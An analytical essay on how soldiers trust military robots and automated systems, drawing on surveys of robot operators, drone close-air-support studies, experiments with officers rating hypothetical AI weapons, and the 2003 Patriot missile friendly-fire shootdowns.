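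Sixteen people in Kolb's survey had given their robot a name, a rank and a medal or badge. Eight of them mostly used aircraft and three mostly used ground robots. That is 2.4% of the aircraft users and 1.9% of the ground robot users, so there is no real difference. Kolb inferred from the counts that aircraft users were more likely to bond with their robots, but his survey included about twice as many aircraft users.

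Combat made more of a difference. Among robot users who had come under attack more than five times, 45% had named their robot and 14% had given it a medal or badge, compared with 23% and 1% of those who had never used a robot in combat. This is some evidence that shared danger affects how soldiers feel about a machine, but the difference in medals exaggerates the effect. The most common awards were the Combat Action Badge, which soldiers typically get for coming under attack, and the Purple Heart, which they get for wounds, so a robot used only in training would not have qualified for either.

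Carpenter (2013) heard more about affection for robots in her interviews for *The Quiet Professional*. She spoke with 23 US bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, for about 40 minutes each. She recruited them mostly through social media and referrals from other participants. She asked about their training, their daily work with robots and their feelings about them, and looked for patterns in the answers. Interviews like these can reveal feelings that a questionnaire would miss, but they can't establish how common those feelings are.

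All 23 defined a robot with words such as "tool", "machine" or "device", but many also talked about their own robots in other ways. A sergeant whom Carpenter calls Brady named his robot Elly and coaxed it along while it pulled bombs apart. Another team, which often slept in its truck, named its robot Danielle so that the youngest member would have "a woman to cuddle with". Jed, a Navy team leader, recalled being angry and a little melancholy when a bomb destroyed his robot, but also happy that he had not lost a teammate instead. "Poor little fella," he added. Ben, from the Air Force, also felt a sense of loss, though far less than he would feel for a wounded friend.

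The interviewees reported that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. Brady would much rather lose a robot than a person, and he didn't think he would miss a particular one. He was reluctant to lose one he had used for four months for a practical reason, which was that each robot had its quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and he would have to learn another's.

Kolb and Carpenter could both be right, partly because they studied different people. Everyone Carpenter interviewed worked in bomb disposal, where a robot often does a job the operator would otherwise have to do in person. Only 57 of Kolb's respondents gave bomb disposal as their speciality, and most of his robot users worked with aircraft. Kolb also wanted to know whether soldiers in general form strong bonds with robots, while Carpenter explored the feelings of a few. Most soldiers may form no strong bond even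 if some name a robot, talk to it and miss it.

The form of the questions also mattered. One of Kolb's respondents wrote that he owed his life to about 30 robots, and that the "death" of each was sad but also a happy event because nobody on his team had died. He sounds much like Jed, and a multiple-choice answer of "slightly sad" would have hidden most of what he felt.

Both studies rely on soldiers' self-reports. Perhaps few operators would admit to holding a robot back out of affection, since that would mean admitting they had put people at risk. Armstrong, in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, reports that Carpenter herself worries that affection could influence operators' decisions, especially if future robots look more like people or animals. A better test would compare how readily operators send familiar and unfamiliar robots towards similar bombs.

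### Attachment without trust

An operator can be fond of a robot and still know when it fails. Carpenter's interviewees described their robots' failures in detail. Aaron, an Army sergeant, said that if his team felt anything towards their robots, it was anger and frustration. The robots often lost radio contact, and sometimes one would start spinning in circles for no reason he could find. Sarah, an Army specialist, had learned that after losing the picture for two or three seconds, she should stop, turn the cameras and work out which way the robot was facing. Jeremy liked robots "a lot" because they had saved lives, but he also listed the faults that could force him to walk out and retrieve one.

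Good calibration requires this kind of detailed knowledge, and the operators seem to have kept it despite their strong affection for the robots. But without a log of the robots' failures, we can't tell whether the operators expected too many failures or too few.

Kolb's figures also suggest that attachment and trust don't always go together. Ground robot users named their machines most often but had a lower opinion of their abilities than aircraft users did. That opinion was reasonable because operators steered most ground robots by remote control, while the Shadow, the most common aircraft in the survey, could land itself and follow a set route. However, intelligence is not the same as reliability, and comparing two groups can't show whether the individuals who named their robots also thought less of them.

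People who had never worked with a robot were the most likely to say that one could do their favourite teammate's job (12%, compared with 5% of aircraft users and 3% of ground robot users). Experience may have lowered people's expectations, but Kolb surveyed everyone only once and could not track whether their opinions changed.

The 16 people who had given their robots a name, a rank and a medal or badge are a possible exception. Of these, 67% thought a robot could do the job of their least favourite teammate, compared with 29% of all robot users. Attachment may have inflated their view of what robots can do, but they may also have had better robots or worse teammates. The group is so small that the result is only weak evidence.

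Attachment could also change how much soldiers rely on a robot without changing how much they trust it. Kolb describes a scenario that someone put to him at the RAND Corporation. A squad leader has to send either a robot or a soldier into a cave where enemy fighters are hiding. The robot has disarmed more than two dozen bombs and would take over 60 days to replace. The soldier is careless and unpopular, and the Army could replace him within 24 hours. A leader who kept the robot back might trust it completely but not want to lose it. An observer who saw only the decision could mistake this for undertrust.

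A remote-controlled robot's success also depends on the person at the controls, a point made in 35 of the 326 comments that Kolb received. Suppose a robot works properly on 90% of tasks, its operator handles it correctly on 90%, and the two kinds of error are independent. Together they succeed on 81% of tasks. With a novice who handles it correctly on only 60%, the same robot succeeds on 54%. The missions painted on Scooby-Doo's head were therefore partly the technician's record, and a colleague who trusted the robot because of them could have been badly disappointed.

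Some of Carpenter's interviewees saw the robot as an extension of themselves, and Armstrong adds that some felt its faults reflected badly on them. When such an operator expresses confidence in a robot, it may be hard to tell how much of that is self-confidence.

### Trials with more autonomous vehicles

When a vehicle can drive itself, soldiers have more of the machine's own behaviour to judge. In the 2020 trial at Fort Carson, soldiers commanded armed robotic vehicles from modified armoured control vehicles. Eight soldiers operated the robotic vehicles or served as their gunners, and four crewed the control vehicles. They trained first in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

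Brewer and colleagues asked the robotic vehicle crews to rate statements about the vehicles from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it 3.50. Both groups rated the vehicles' autonomous capability even lower, at 1.43 and 2.00. Operators gave the cameras and related systems 26 out of 100 for trust, about half the gunners' score. Soldiers did many tasks by hand even after substantial training.

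The crews nevertheless shot fairly well. Four crews each completed seven live-fire engagements and reached the qualifying score of 70 points in 23 of the 28. Three of the crews scored at least 600 points out of 700. The least experienced crew scored 299 because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

Low trust alongside good scores does not necessarily show undertrust, because the scores measured what crews and machines achieved together, with people doing much of the work. A crew could have switched off the automatic driving and still hit every target. The soldiers had good reasons to drive by hand, since the vehicles had technical problems and, for safety, could not go as fast when they drove themselves. Brewer and colleagues report trust ratings and gunnery scores without testing whether they were related, and four crews would have been too few to find out. To judge calibration,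 they would have needed to count how often the automation did its own job correctly.

The gunners' ratings may also reflect the system's reputation. They thought the automatic driving was poor although they had not used it themselves, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, the gunners sensibly relied on people with direct experience, but their low ratings add little independent evidence that the system was bad.

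In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to find ways to ensure that AI systems are trustworthy, with a focus on how people interact with them. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the Army's Armaments Center to measure soldiers' trust in weapons that use AI. The researchers collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, including a table-top war game, a virtual battlefield, field exercises and live fire.

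Existing questionnaires on trust in automation had mostly been tested on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience, so the researchers wrote their own. It let soldiers choose between AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to vary together. Three of the four groups made sense, covering whether the device worked and followed the plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust whose answers ran in the wrong direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues accept that the questionnaire may not measure trust clearly, and suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

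Choosing a comrade over a machine would also be a poor measure of calibration. A soldier who expects a drone to succeed 90% of the time and a comrade 95% of the time would choose the comrade every time, even if the estimate for the drone were exactly right.

Some of the events could provide a better test. In one field exercise, 11 members of a platoon rated their trust in an armed drone before training, after training, and after each of two stages of missions. On the virtual battlefield, researchers measured performance and reliance as well as trust. At the live-fire event, 18 soldiers worked in three groups whose drones performed with varying success, and the exercise with the drones ended when all three had broken. If soldiers with the more successful drones trusted them more, that would at least show that their trust responded to performance. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing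 the data and do not report whether this happened.

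## Ground troops choosing between crewed and remotely piloted aircraft

Soldiers under fire can call for close air support, air strikes on enemies near friendly troops. In the US military, a joint terminal attack controller on the ground directs these strikes. The controller tells the aircrew where the target and the friendly troops are, checks that the crew is looking at the right target, and clears them to fire. Joint fires observers supply targeting information but cannot take over the controller's job. In a "danger close" strike, the weapon lands so near friendly troops that it could easily injure them, and the ground commander must explicitly approve it.

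The controller may know the pilot only as a voice on the radio. The pilot may be overhead in a jet or flying a Predator or Reaper drone from a distant base. Because a person flies the aircraft in both cases, a controller who prefers the pilot overhead is not choosing human judgement over a machine's. Close air support is therefore a good setting for studying the effect of shared risk, which can be a sign of care and effort in a human partner, but close air support provides much weaker evidence about trust in AI.

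### The pilot overhead

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider questioned about 450 controllers and observers between 2014 and early 2015. They recruited them at bases across the United States and through veterans' groups and controllers' social media sites. The respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in hypothetical missions that varied the risk to the aircrew, the troops on the ground, the mission itself and civilians (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016, *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*).

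Most respondents preferred crewed aircraft when troops were in danger. Macdonald and Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 that almost 90% preferred them when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high, and 63% did when both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one crewed A-10, a slow jet built for close air support, than ten remotely piloted aircraft.

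Many of the troops who preferred crewed aircraft gave reasons that concerned the pilot. They wanted reassurance, which they called a "warm fuzzy", from someone who had "skin in the game" because they were flying low enough to be in danger. Some pictured drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops. Most knew that a person was flying the drone, and a few knew the pilots.

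The percentages fit this explanation only loosely. If a pilot's exposure to danger were the main attraction, the preference for crewed aircraft should have been stronger when the aircrew was at high risk, but it was weaker. Some respondents may have wanted to spare the pilot, or realised that a downed jet could not help them.

A pilot's danger also does little to prevent friendly fire. Unlike a mechanic who has to ride in the vehicle they repaired, a pilot who bombs the wrong ridge isn't physically endangered by the mistake. The danger comes from the enemy, and it could make the pilot hurry or stay away. One controller told the researchers that aircrews who are afraid "won't come", while those who think they can do the job will do everything they can to help.

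Controllers also had practical reasons for their choice. More than 100 survey answers named a particular aircraft, although the survey had not asked for one. The A-10 accounted for 48% of these and the AC-130, another aircraft used mainly for close air support, for 13%. The F-16, a faster jet with many other missions, got 9%. Controllers liked the A-10's gun and its ability to fly slowly and stay in the area. They also wanted pilots who had trained mainly to support ground troops, and one said that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform". These judgements of competence could be correct.

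Another practical reason to prefer crewed aircraft is the pilot's wider view. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), an op-ed from the think tank CNAS, explains that drone pilots see sharp video of the ground but only through a "soda straw", without the wider context. A pilot in a cockpit can take in the battlefield much faster, which matters when friendly and enemy troops are close together. A controller who preferred crewed aircraft for this reason would be responding to a real difference between the aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider argued that better drones would not solve the trust problem, but better cameras and data links might remove this part of it.

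Researchers could separate the effects of a crew's view and its exposure to danger on controllers' trust by comparing drone crews who work in different places. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, mention plans to fly drones from bases in the war zone and from airborne "motherships", where the crews would share some of the risk of combat. These crews could use the same aircraft and cameras as crews on another continent. If controllers trusted the nearby crews more, the view could not be the reason. Shared danger might explain it, although being nearby could also make it easier to talk to the troops.

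### Experience with drones

Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, define confidence as the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can carry out a mission effectively, and trust as the willingness to use it for that mission. Their "confidence" is close to an expectation of reliability, and their "trust" is close to reliance. A controller could be confident that a Reaper would hit a building but ask for a jet because the jet carries a bigger bomb. Macdonald and Schneider could not find how much confidence it takes to create trust, perhaps because controllers were not yet confident enough in drones.

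They also expected experience to make controllers more willing to use drones. On average, respondents had worked with uncrewed aircraft in 20% of the missions they had directed. Those above that average were slightly more likely to prefer drones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .308). Neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having directed an armed drone in combat made a significant difference.

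The link between personal contact with drone crews and controllers' preferences was less clear. Controllers had met the crew beforehand in 12% of missions with crewed aircraft and 6% of missions with drones. They had spoken to the crew by phone in 30% of crewed missions and 13% of drone missions. Among controllers who had more contact than average with drone crews, the shares who preferred drones and who had no preference were both twice as high. This difference was not significant either (p = .1146).

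A doubling can fail to reach statistical significance if few people are involved. For example, if 19 of 380 controllers with little contact preferred drones and 6 of 60 with a lot of contact did, the share would rise from 5% to 10%, but p would be about .12. The survey therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect of familiarity, though it probably rules out one large enough to make most controllers prefer drones.

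Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because nobody assigned controllers to drone missions at random. Controllers with the most drone experience tended to serve in special operations units, where they might have worked with better crews or on missions that suited drones. For security reasons, Macdonald and Schneider did not ask respondents whether they belonged to such a unit.

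Even if experience made no difference, the controllers could still have been right. They may have worked with drones and found them worse when troops were in danger, or they may equally have seen drones do well and kept a mistaken preference anyway. The survey did not record what the controllers saw, so its results cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

### What the strike record can show

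Jon Askonas, a researcher, and Colby Howard, who directed both crewed and uncrewed aircraft as a controller in Iraq, argue that most respondents were unfamiliar with armed drones, which were scarce outside special operations before about 2010. They think the question about ten remotely piloted A-10s measured affection for a proven aircraft, just as a cavalryman in 1913 might have chosen one horse over ten motor vehicles. Macdonald and Schneider's later figure of 20% suggests that the average respondent had more drone experience than Askonas and Howard supposed, though a few controllers may have had most of that experience.

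Askonas and Howard also point to friendly fire. They count one documented drone strike on US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens by crewed aircraft. They concede that the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. Predators and Reapers carried out only about 7% of US Air Force strikes in the region in 2015 and 9% in 2016. Suppose that their share was 8% throughout and that drones caused one of 25 friendly-fire incidents. If both kinds of aircraft were equally dangerous per strike, drones would have caused two of the 25 on average, with a 39% chance of one or none. The count gives no sign that drones were worse, but it is also poor evidence that they were safer.

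Askonas and Howard also argue that danger does not make pilots better at supporting troops. Remote pilots can ignore the danger to their aircraft and stay to help. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down any fixed-wing aircraft flying close air support, so the pilots overhead were in less danger than the phrase "skin in the game" implies.

Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had never tested whether the controllers' perceptions were accurate. They had wanted to know what drove the preference for crewed aircraft, and did not claim that pilots should risk their lives to reassure troops. This fairly answers some of the criticism, but it also limits what anyone can conclude about calibration. The study offers evidence of what controllers preferred and why they thought they preferred it. Showing undertrust would also require evidence that drones were more reliable than controllers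 believed.

Two months later, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) offered some evidence from combat. Its nine military authors, most of whom had experience flying drones, quote a unit commander on the endless demand for close air support from drones as allied forces retook the Syrian city of Raqqa from ISIS. In Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were danger close, some within 25 metres of friendly forces. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers fired over 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40% of the coalition's strikes.

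These figures show that controllers were willing to use drones near friendly troops, which is what Macdonald and Schneider meant by trust, but not that controllers preferred drones in general. Anderson and colleagues explain that jets typically carried bombs too large to use within a few dozen metres of friendly troops, whereas the Reaper's Hellfire missile has a small warhead. A controller who generally preferred crewed aircraft might therefore still choose a Reaper to strike a sniper in an alley. Also, many of the friendly troops in these battles were local allies, so the controller's own life may not have been at risk.

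Anderson and colleagues also criticise the sample. Observers are not certified to direct strikes, and about half of Marine controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft, who might favour such aircraft. Respondents recruited one another, which can fill a survey with like-minded friends. Several of the critics had a stake of their own, because they belonged to the community whose reputation was at issue.

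But Anderson and colleagues also give reasons why controllers might have been right to be wary. Since 2001, Air Force Predator crews had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighter crews received. They accept that poor training, bad radios and immature tactics were problems at various times, and say that standards later rose. A controller who preferred a jet in 2012 may have judged the drones of that time correctly, but the same preference could have become undertrust by 2017 if the crews had improved and the controller had not noticed.

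Testing for undertrust would require controllers' predictions as well as strike results. Researchers could describe a type of strike and ask controllers how often each aircraft would hit the target without harming friendly troops. Suppose controllers expected drones to succeed 70% of the time and jets 90%, and the true figures were 85% and 90%. They would undertrust drones by 15 percentage points but still be right to choose the jet.

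Controllers tend to send drones and jets on different jobs, so a simple comparison of accuracy might make whichever aircraft got the easier shots look better. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to match strikes by distance from friendly troops, type of target, weapon, weather and the quality of the controller's information.

Friendly-fire deaths would be too rare to show whether jets or drones are safer for ground troops. Even if all 300 missiles at Manbij had landed near friendly troops without hurting any, researchers could rule out only failure rates above about 1%. If jets hit friendly troops in one danger-close strike per thousand and drones in two, researchers would need about 23,500 such strikes by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Predators and Reapers carried out an average of 1,576 strikes a year in 2014 and 2015, according to Anderson and colleagues.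 At that rate, drones would need about 15 years to reach 23,500, even if every strike were danger close.

More frequent errors, such as picking out the wrong building, missing by more than a set distance, or taking too long to fire, would be easier to study. Armed forces may record some of these, but outsiders have had trouble getting reliable data. Zenko and Wolf compared the precision of drone and crewed air strikes in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?* and found no source that was wholly reliable or that they could verify independently.

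### Officers judging AI systems on paper

The controllers had to guess how reliable an aircraft would be. In an October 2023 experiment, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, avoided this problem by telling officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how well hypothetical AI systems performed (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The services choose many of their generals and admirals from officers trained at these colleges.

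Lushenko asked the officers to imagine that the Army was using a new AI technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. They each rated their trust in nine versions of it on a five-point scale. According to his short account for West Point's Modern War Institute, nearly 100 officers made more than 800 ratings. The officers were a convenience sample and did not represent the US military as a whole.

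A computer randomly varied nine features of the system. These included where it operated (on the ground, in the air or in space), its purpose, its precision and how much control people kept. The descriptions also gave the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the kind of regulation and another country that used the technology. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed trust on average. The table converts his main results to a scale from 0 to 100.

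| Change in the system | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +9 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −9 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +7 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +5 |

Precision is the feature closest to reliability, and trust rose with it. The average trust rating was 59 for moderate precision, 62 for substantial and 70 for maximum. This suggests that officers take accuracy into account when told what it is.

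Civilian deaths had almost three times as much effect. Many officers seem to have judged whether the results were acceptable as well as whether the system would work. One said they would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. An officer who finds the results unacceptable might give a low rating even while expecting the system to work as designed. On a five-point trust scale, this moral objection looks the same as doubt about reliability.

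The effect of regulation is also hard to classify. Lushenko varied international regulation and precision separately, so the regulated hypothetical systems were no more precise than the others. Officers who trusted regulated systems more may have been using an irrelevant cue, or they may have thought that regulation would ensure legal use, which the descriptions did not otherwise guarantee. One officer wanted international oversight to make sure the system complied with international law.

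Full autonomy reduced trust even though the descriptions separately gave the system's precision and results, and trust was especially low when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wanted a strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable, a requirement that good test results could satisfy. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". Taken literally, this means the officer would not let trust follow reliability, although the same officer accepted that AI would be a big part of the future.

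Lushenko found no significant effect of which other country had adopted the technology. This is mildly reassuring, because another country adopting a system is weak evidence that it works. One officer reasoned that if China had the technology, it might also have developed ways to counter it, which would be a sensible reason for caution.

Whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space made no significant difference to the officers' trust either. Lushenko had predicted more trust in ground systems, partly because of Macdonald and Schneider's findings about troops under fire. His result does not contradict theirs, because the officers were rating written descriptions and were not under fire, and none of the descriptions offered a choice between a pilot in danger and one at a safe distance.

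Lushenko presents the experiment as a study of AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a war. But the officers read about an army's new technology and its effects in combat, so their answers probably apply better to battlefield systems. He argues that senior officers use similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that later surveys describe strategic decisions explicitly.

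A month later he ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate ones, particularly when the systems contributed a lot to the mission. The cadets knew how inaccurate the systems were, so this isn't necessarily overtrust. They may have cared more about winning or less about errors.

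*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment that compared trust with support. Lushenko assigned war college officers to five groups. Four read about AI that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and a baseline group read a version without these details. Compared with the baseline, trust in strategic AI was 18.8% lower under machine oversight and 10.5% lower under human oversight.

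The officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they felt obliged to back technology the services already planned to use. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast by Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, he attributes this to senior leaders repeatedly saying that AI will be decisive in war. The experiment did not test that explanation, and officers might also support a system they distrust because they think the alternatives are worse. Either way, they could order their units to use it, and the soldiers relying on it might not trust it any more than the officers did.

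## Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war

The officers in Lushenko's study knew how precise each hypothetical system was and had time to think about it, but US Army Patriot missile crews had a minute or less to judge real software during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The crews shot down two friendly jets that the software had classified as enemy missiles, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

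### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers sit at screens. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". Computers calculate the object's altitude, speed and path, then use these to distinguish aircraft from various types of missile (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, MIT Technology Review, 2005). The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The soldiers see the computers' conclusion as an icon and, if they have time, can call up the data behind it, such as the object's speed.

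In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if a soldier authorises it, while in automatic mode, it fires unless a soldier stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. A crew that does nothing in automatic mode is relying completely on the software, whether or not the crew trusts it.

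Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where classification errors are more likely, and the Army initially told units not to use automatic mode. Engineers later adapted Patriot to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for soldiers to control every step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

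### The three incidents

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into a Patriot battery's shooting down of a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March 2003. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. when the Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both men in the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

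The F-16 incident took place the next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, though some later accounts put it on 25 March. The pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He mistook the Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody.

It is unclear what the Patriot crew saw or did. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that they had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. But Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, said in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that people there had mistaken the F-16's missile for a mortar attack, so StrategyPage's account may be a garbled version of his. More than a year later, the US military had still not explained the incident. The incident is therefore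 poor evidence of how much the crew trusted the software.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier after a mission over Iraq. Two Patriot batteries and their command centre reported a ballistic missile that appeared to be heading for one of the batteries. The operators had only seconds to respond. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the matching reports had made them "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The battery launched two interceptors, which shot down White's jet and killed him.

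Hawley describes a misunderstanding in the final seconds before the launch. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second look at each target, but had left the batteries in automatic mode. The officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a launcher would fire once it became ready. According to Central Command's summary, operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley thinks radar interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor found White's jet while searching for the nonexistent missile.

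The physicist Theodore Postol suspects that batteries close together picked up one another's radar signals. If so, the three reports that reassured the operators may have had the same cause and been little stronger evidence than a single report.

### What the inquiries found

The British inquiry found that crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused more on generic threats than on false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also broad, because its designers had based it on missiles from around the world.

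Other failures made the error harder to catch. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the soldiers had only a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked one set of IFF codes. The inquiry lists these as contributing factors, along with poor planning of air routes, but does not estimate how much each mattered.

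The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reached similar conclusions about Patriot's performance. IFF had worked very poorly, as it often had in exercises, and batteries were badly connected to other air defence systems. The board also criticised Patriot's displays and its largely automatic operation. It found that "operators were trained to trust the system's software", an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq launched few missiles, and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

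This ratio affects how much crews should have trusted a missile icon. If the software had correctly identified all nine missiles that Patriots engaged, but had also displayed one friendly flight in 500 as a missile, crews would have seen 82 false missiles and nine real ones. Only about 10% of the missile icons would have been right. For at least half to be right, the software could have misclassified no more than about one friendly flight in 4,600.

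The board nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because it had intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. Crews therefore had good reason to trust Patriot to hit a missile, but much less to trust it to recognise one. Telling crews to trust "the system" does not distinguish between those tasks.

### Trust as Army policy

Hawley argues that the Army taught its crews to trust Patriot too much. In his account, success in 1991 made the Army complacent, and it came to rely on automatic mode. It then gave operators less training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Training consisted largely of rote drills and gave soldiers little practice in deciding when the software might be wrong. They qualified by carrying out procedures correctly.

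This kind of trust does not depend on each operator's opinion, since a soldier may privately doubt the software but still follow the drill and act as if it is right. Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control. The soldier at the console can intervene in principle but has never learned when to.

The Army had evidence that should have made it more cautious. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high" levels of friendly fire in Patriot tests in the early 1990s, and further problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, Patriots with simulated missiles would have shot down four F-16s. Philip Coyle, who oversaw Pentagon testing until 2001, said that hitting targets had taken priority over avoiding friendly aircraft. The trust taught to crews was largely unwarranted by the criterion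 that Jacovi and colleagues propose, because it did not fall when the tests went badly.

Hawley had warned of these dangers in a 1992 paper, before the accidents. He also has a stake in this explanation, because it proves him right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's air defence chief, asked for a study of the crews partly because he saw "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

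The Army later changed its training so that soldiers practised questioning the software's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong, but says that training remained too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### Patriot's reputation after 1991

Reputation can lead soldiers to trust one another, and Patriot had been famous since the Gulf War. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush said it had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* report much lower later estimates.

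| Who made the estimate | Patriot's success against Scuds in 1991 |
|---|---|
| President Bush, February 1991 | 41 of 42 |
| The Army, early claim | 45 of 47 |
| The Army, April 1992 | about 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel |
| Congressional investigators, 1992 | at most 4 of 47 |
| Postol, from video of 28 engagements | no warheads destroyed |

Patriots often exploded near Scuds without destroying them, and from the ground this could look like a hit. Postol also thought the Army had counted some misses as successes because the Scuds landed where they did little damage. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report from Congress's auditors, found strong evidence of a kill in about 9% of cases and weaker evidence in another 16%. These figures are not a success rate, because the Army had not collected the data needed to calculate one.

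If the congressional investigators were right, an operator who believed Bush's figure in 1991 would have overtrusted Patriot by about 90 percentage points. But the investigators and the Army disagreed about whether Patriots destroyed Scuds, while the crews of 2003 had to decide whether a radar track was a missile at all. Even from a perfect record against Scuds, they could have learned little about how the software would perform with many friendly jets in the air.

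There is little evidence that this reputation influenced the crews. Hawley makes the connection from long experience, but he gives no data on what operators in 2003 believed about the 1991 Gulf War. Brigadier General Howard Bromberg, who commanded Patriot units in the region, cited test shots when he told Riggs why he was confident in the newest Patriot missile. Other officers and soldiers may have been thinking of the Gulf War, but nobody seems to have asked them.

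An indirect influence is more plausible. Joseph Cirincione, who led the congressional investigation, says that a lot of money went into Patriot because everyone thought it had succeeded. If the same belief led commanders to favour automatic mode and cut training, it could have affected how young operators behaved in 2003, even those who had never heard of the Scud campaign. Interviews with the people who wrote the training could test this better than interviews with crews.

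Patriot had a worse reputation among pilots. Many allied pilots feared Patriots more than any of Iraq's surface-to-air missiles, according to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in the military blog Trench Art. This was partly because Patriot radars had repeatedly locked on to their aircraft. Shortly before he died, White wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

### How much choice the crews had

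Trust may have made little difference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, blames the way the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed Patriot. They did not test how well soldiers could handle it until late in development, when major changes had become too difficult. Testers had already found that the software could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but the developers had not fixed the problem and trainers had not taught crews about it. The study argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the software.

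Crews also had reason to fire because a missile they failed to stop could kill far more people than a mistaken shot. In 1991 a Scud that a Patriot battery failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. Suppose a missile would kill 28 people if the crew held fire, a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, and Patriots never missed. To minimise expected deaths, a crew should fire whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds 2 in 30, or about 7%, so it could sensibly fire even while believing that the icon was probably wrong.

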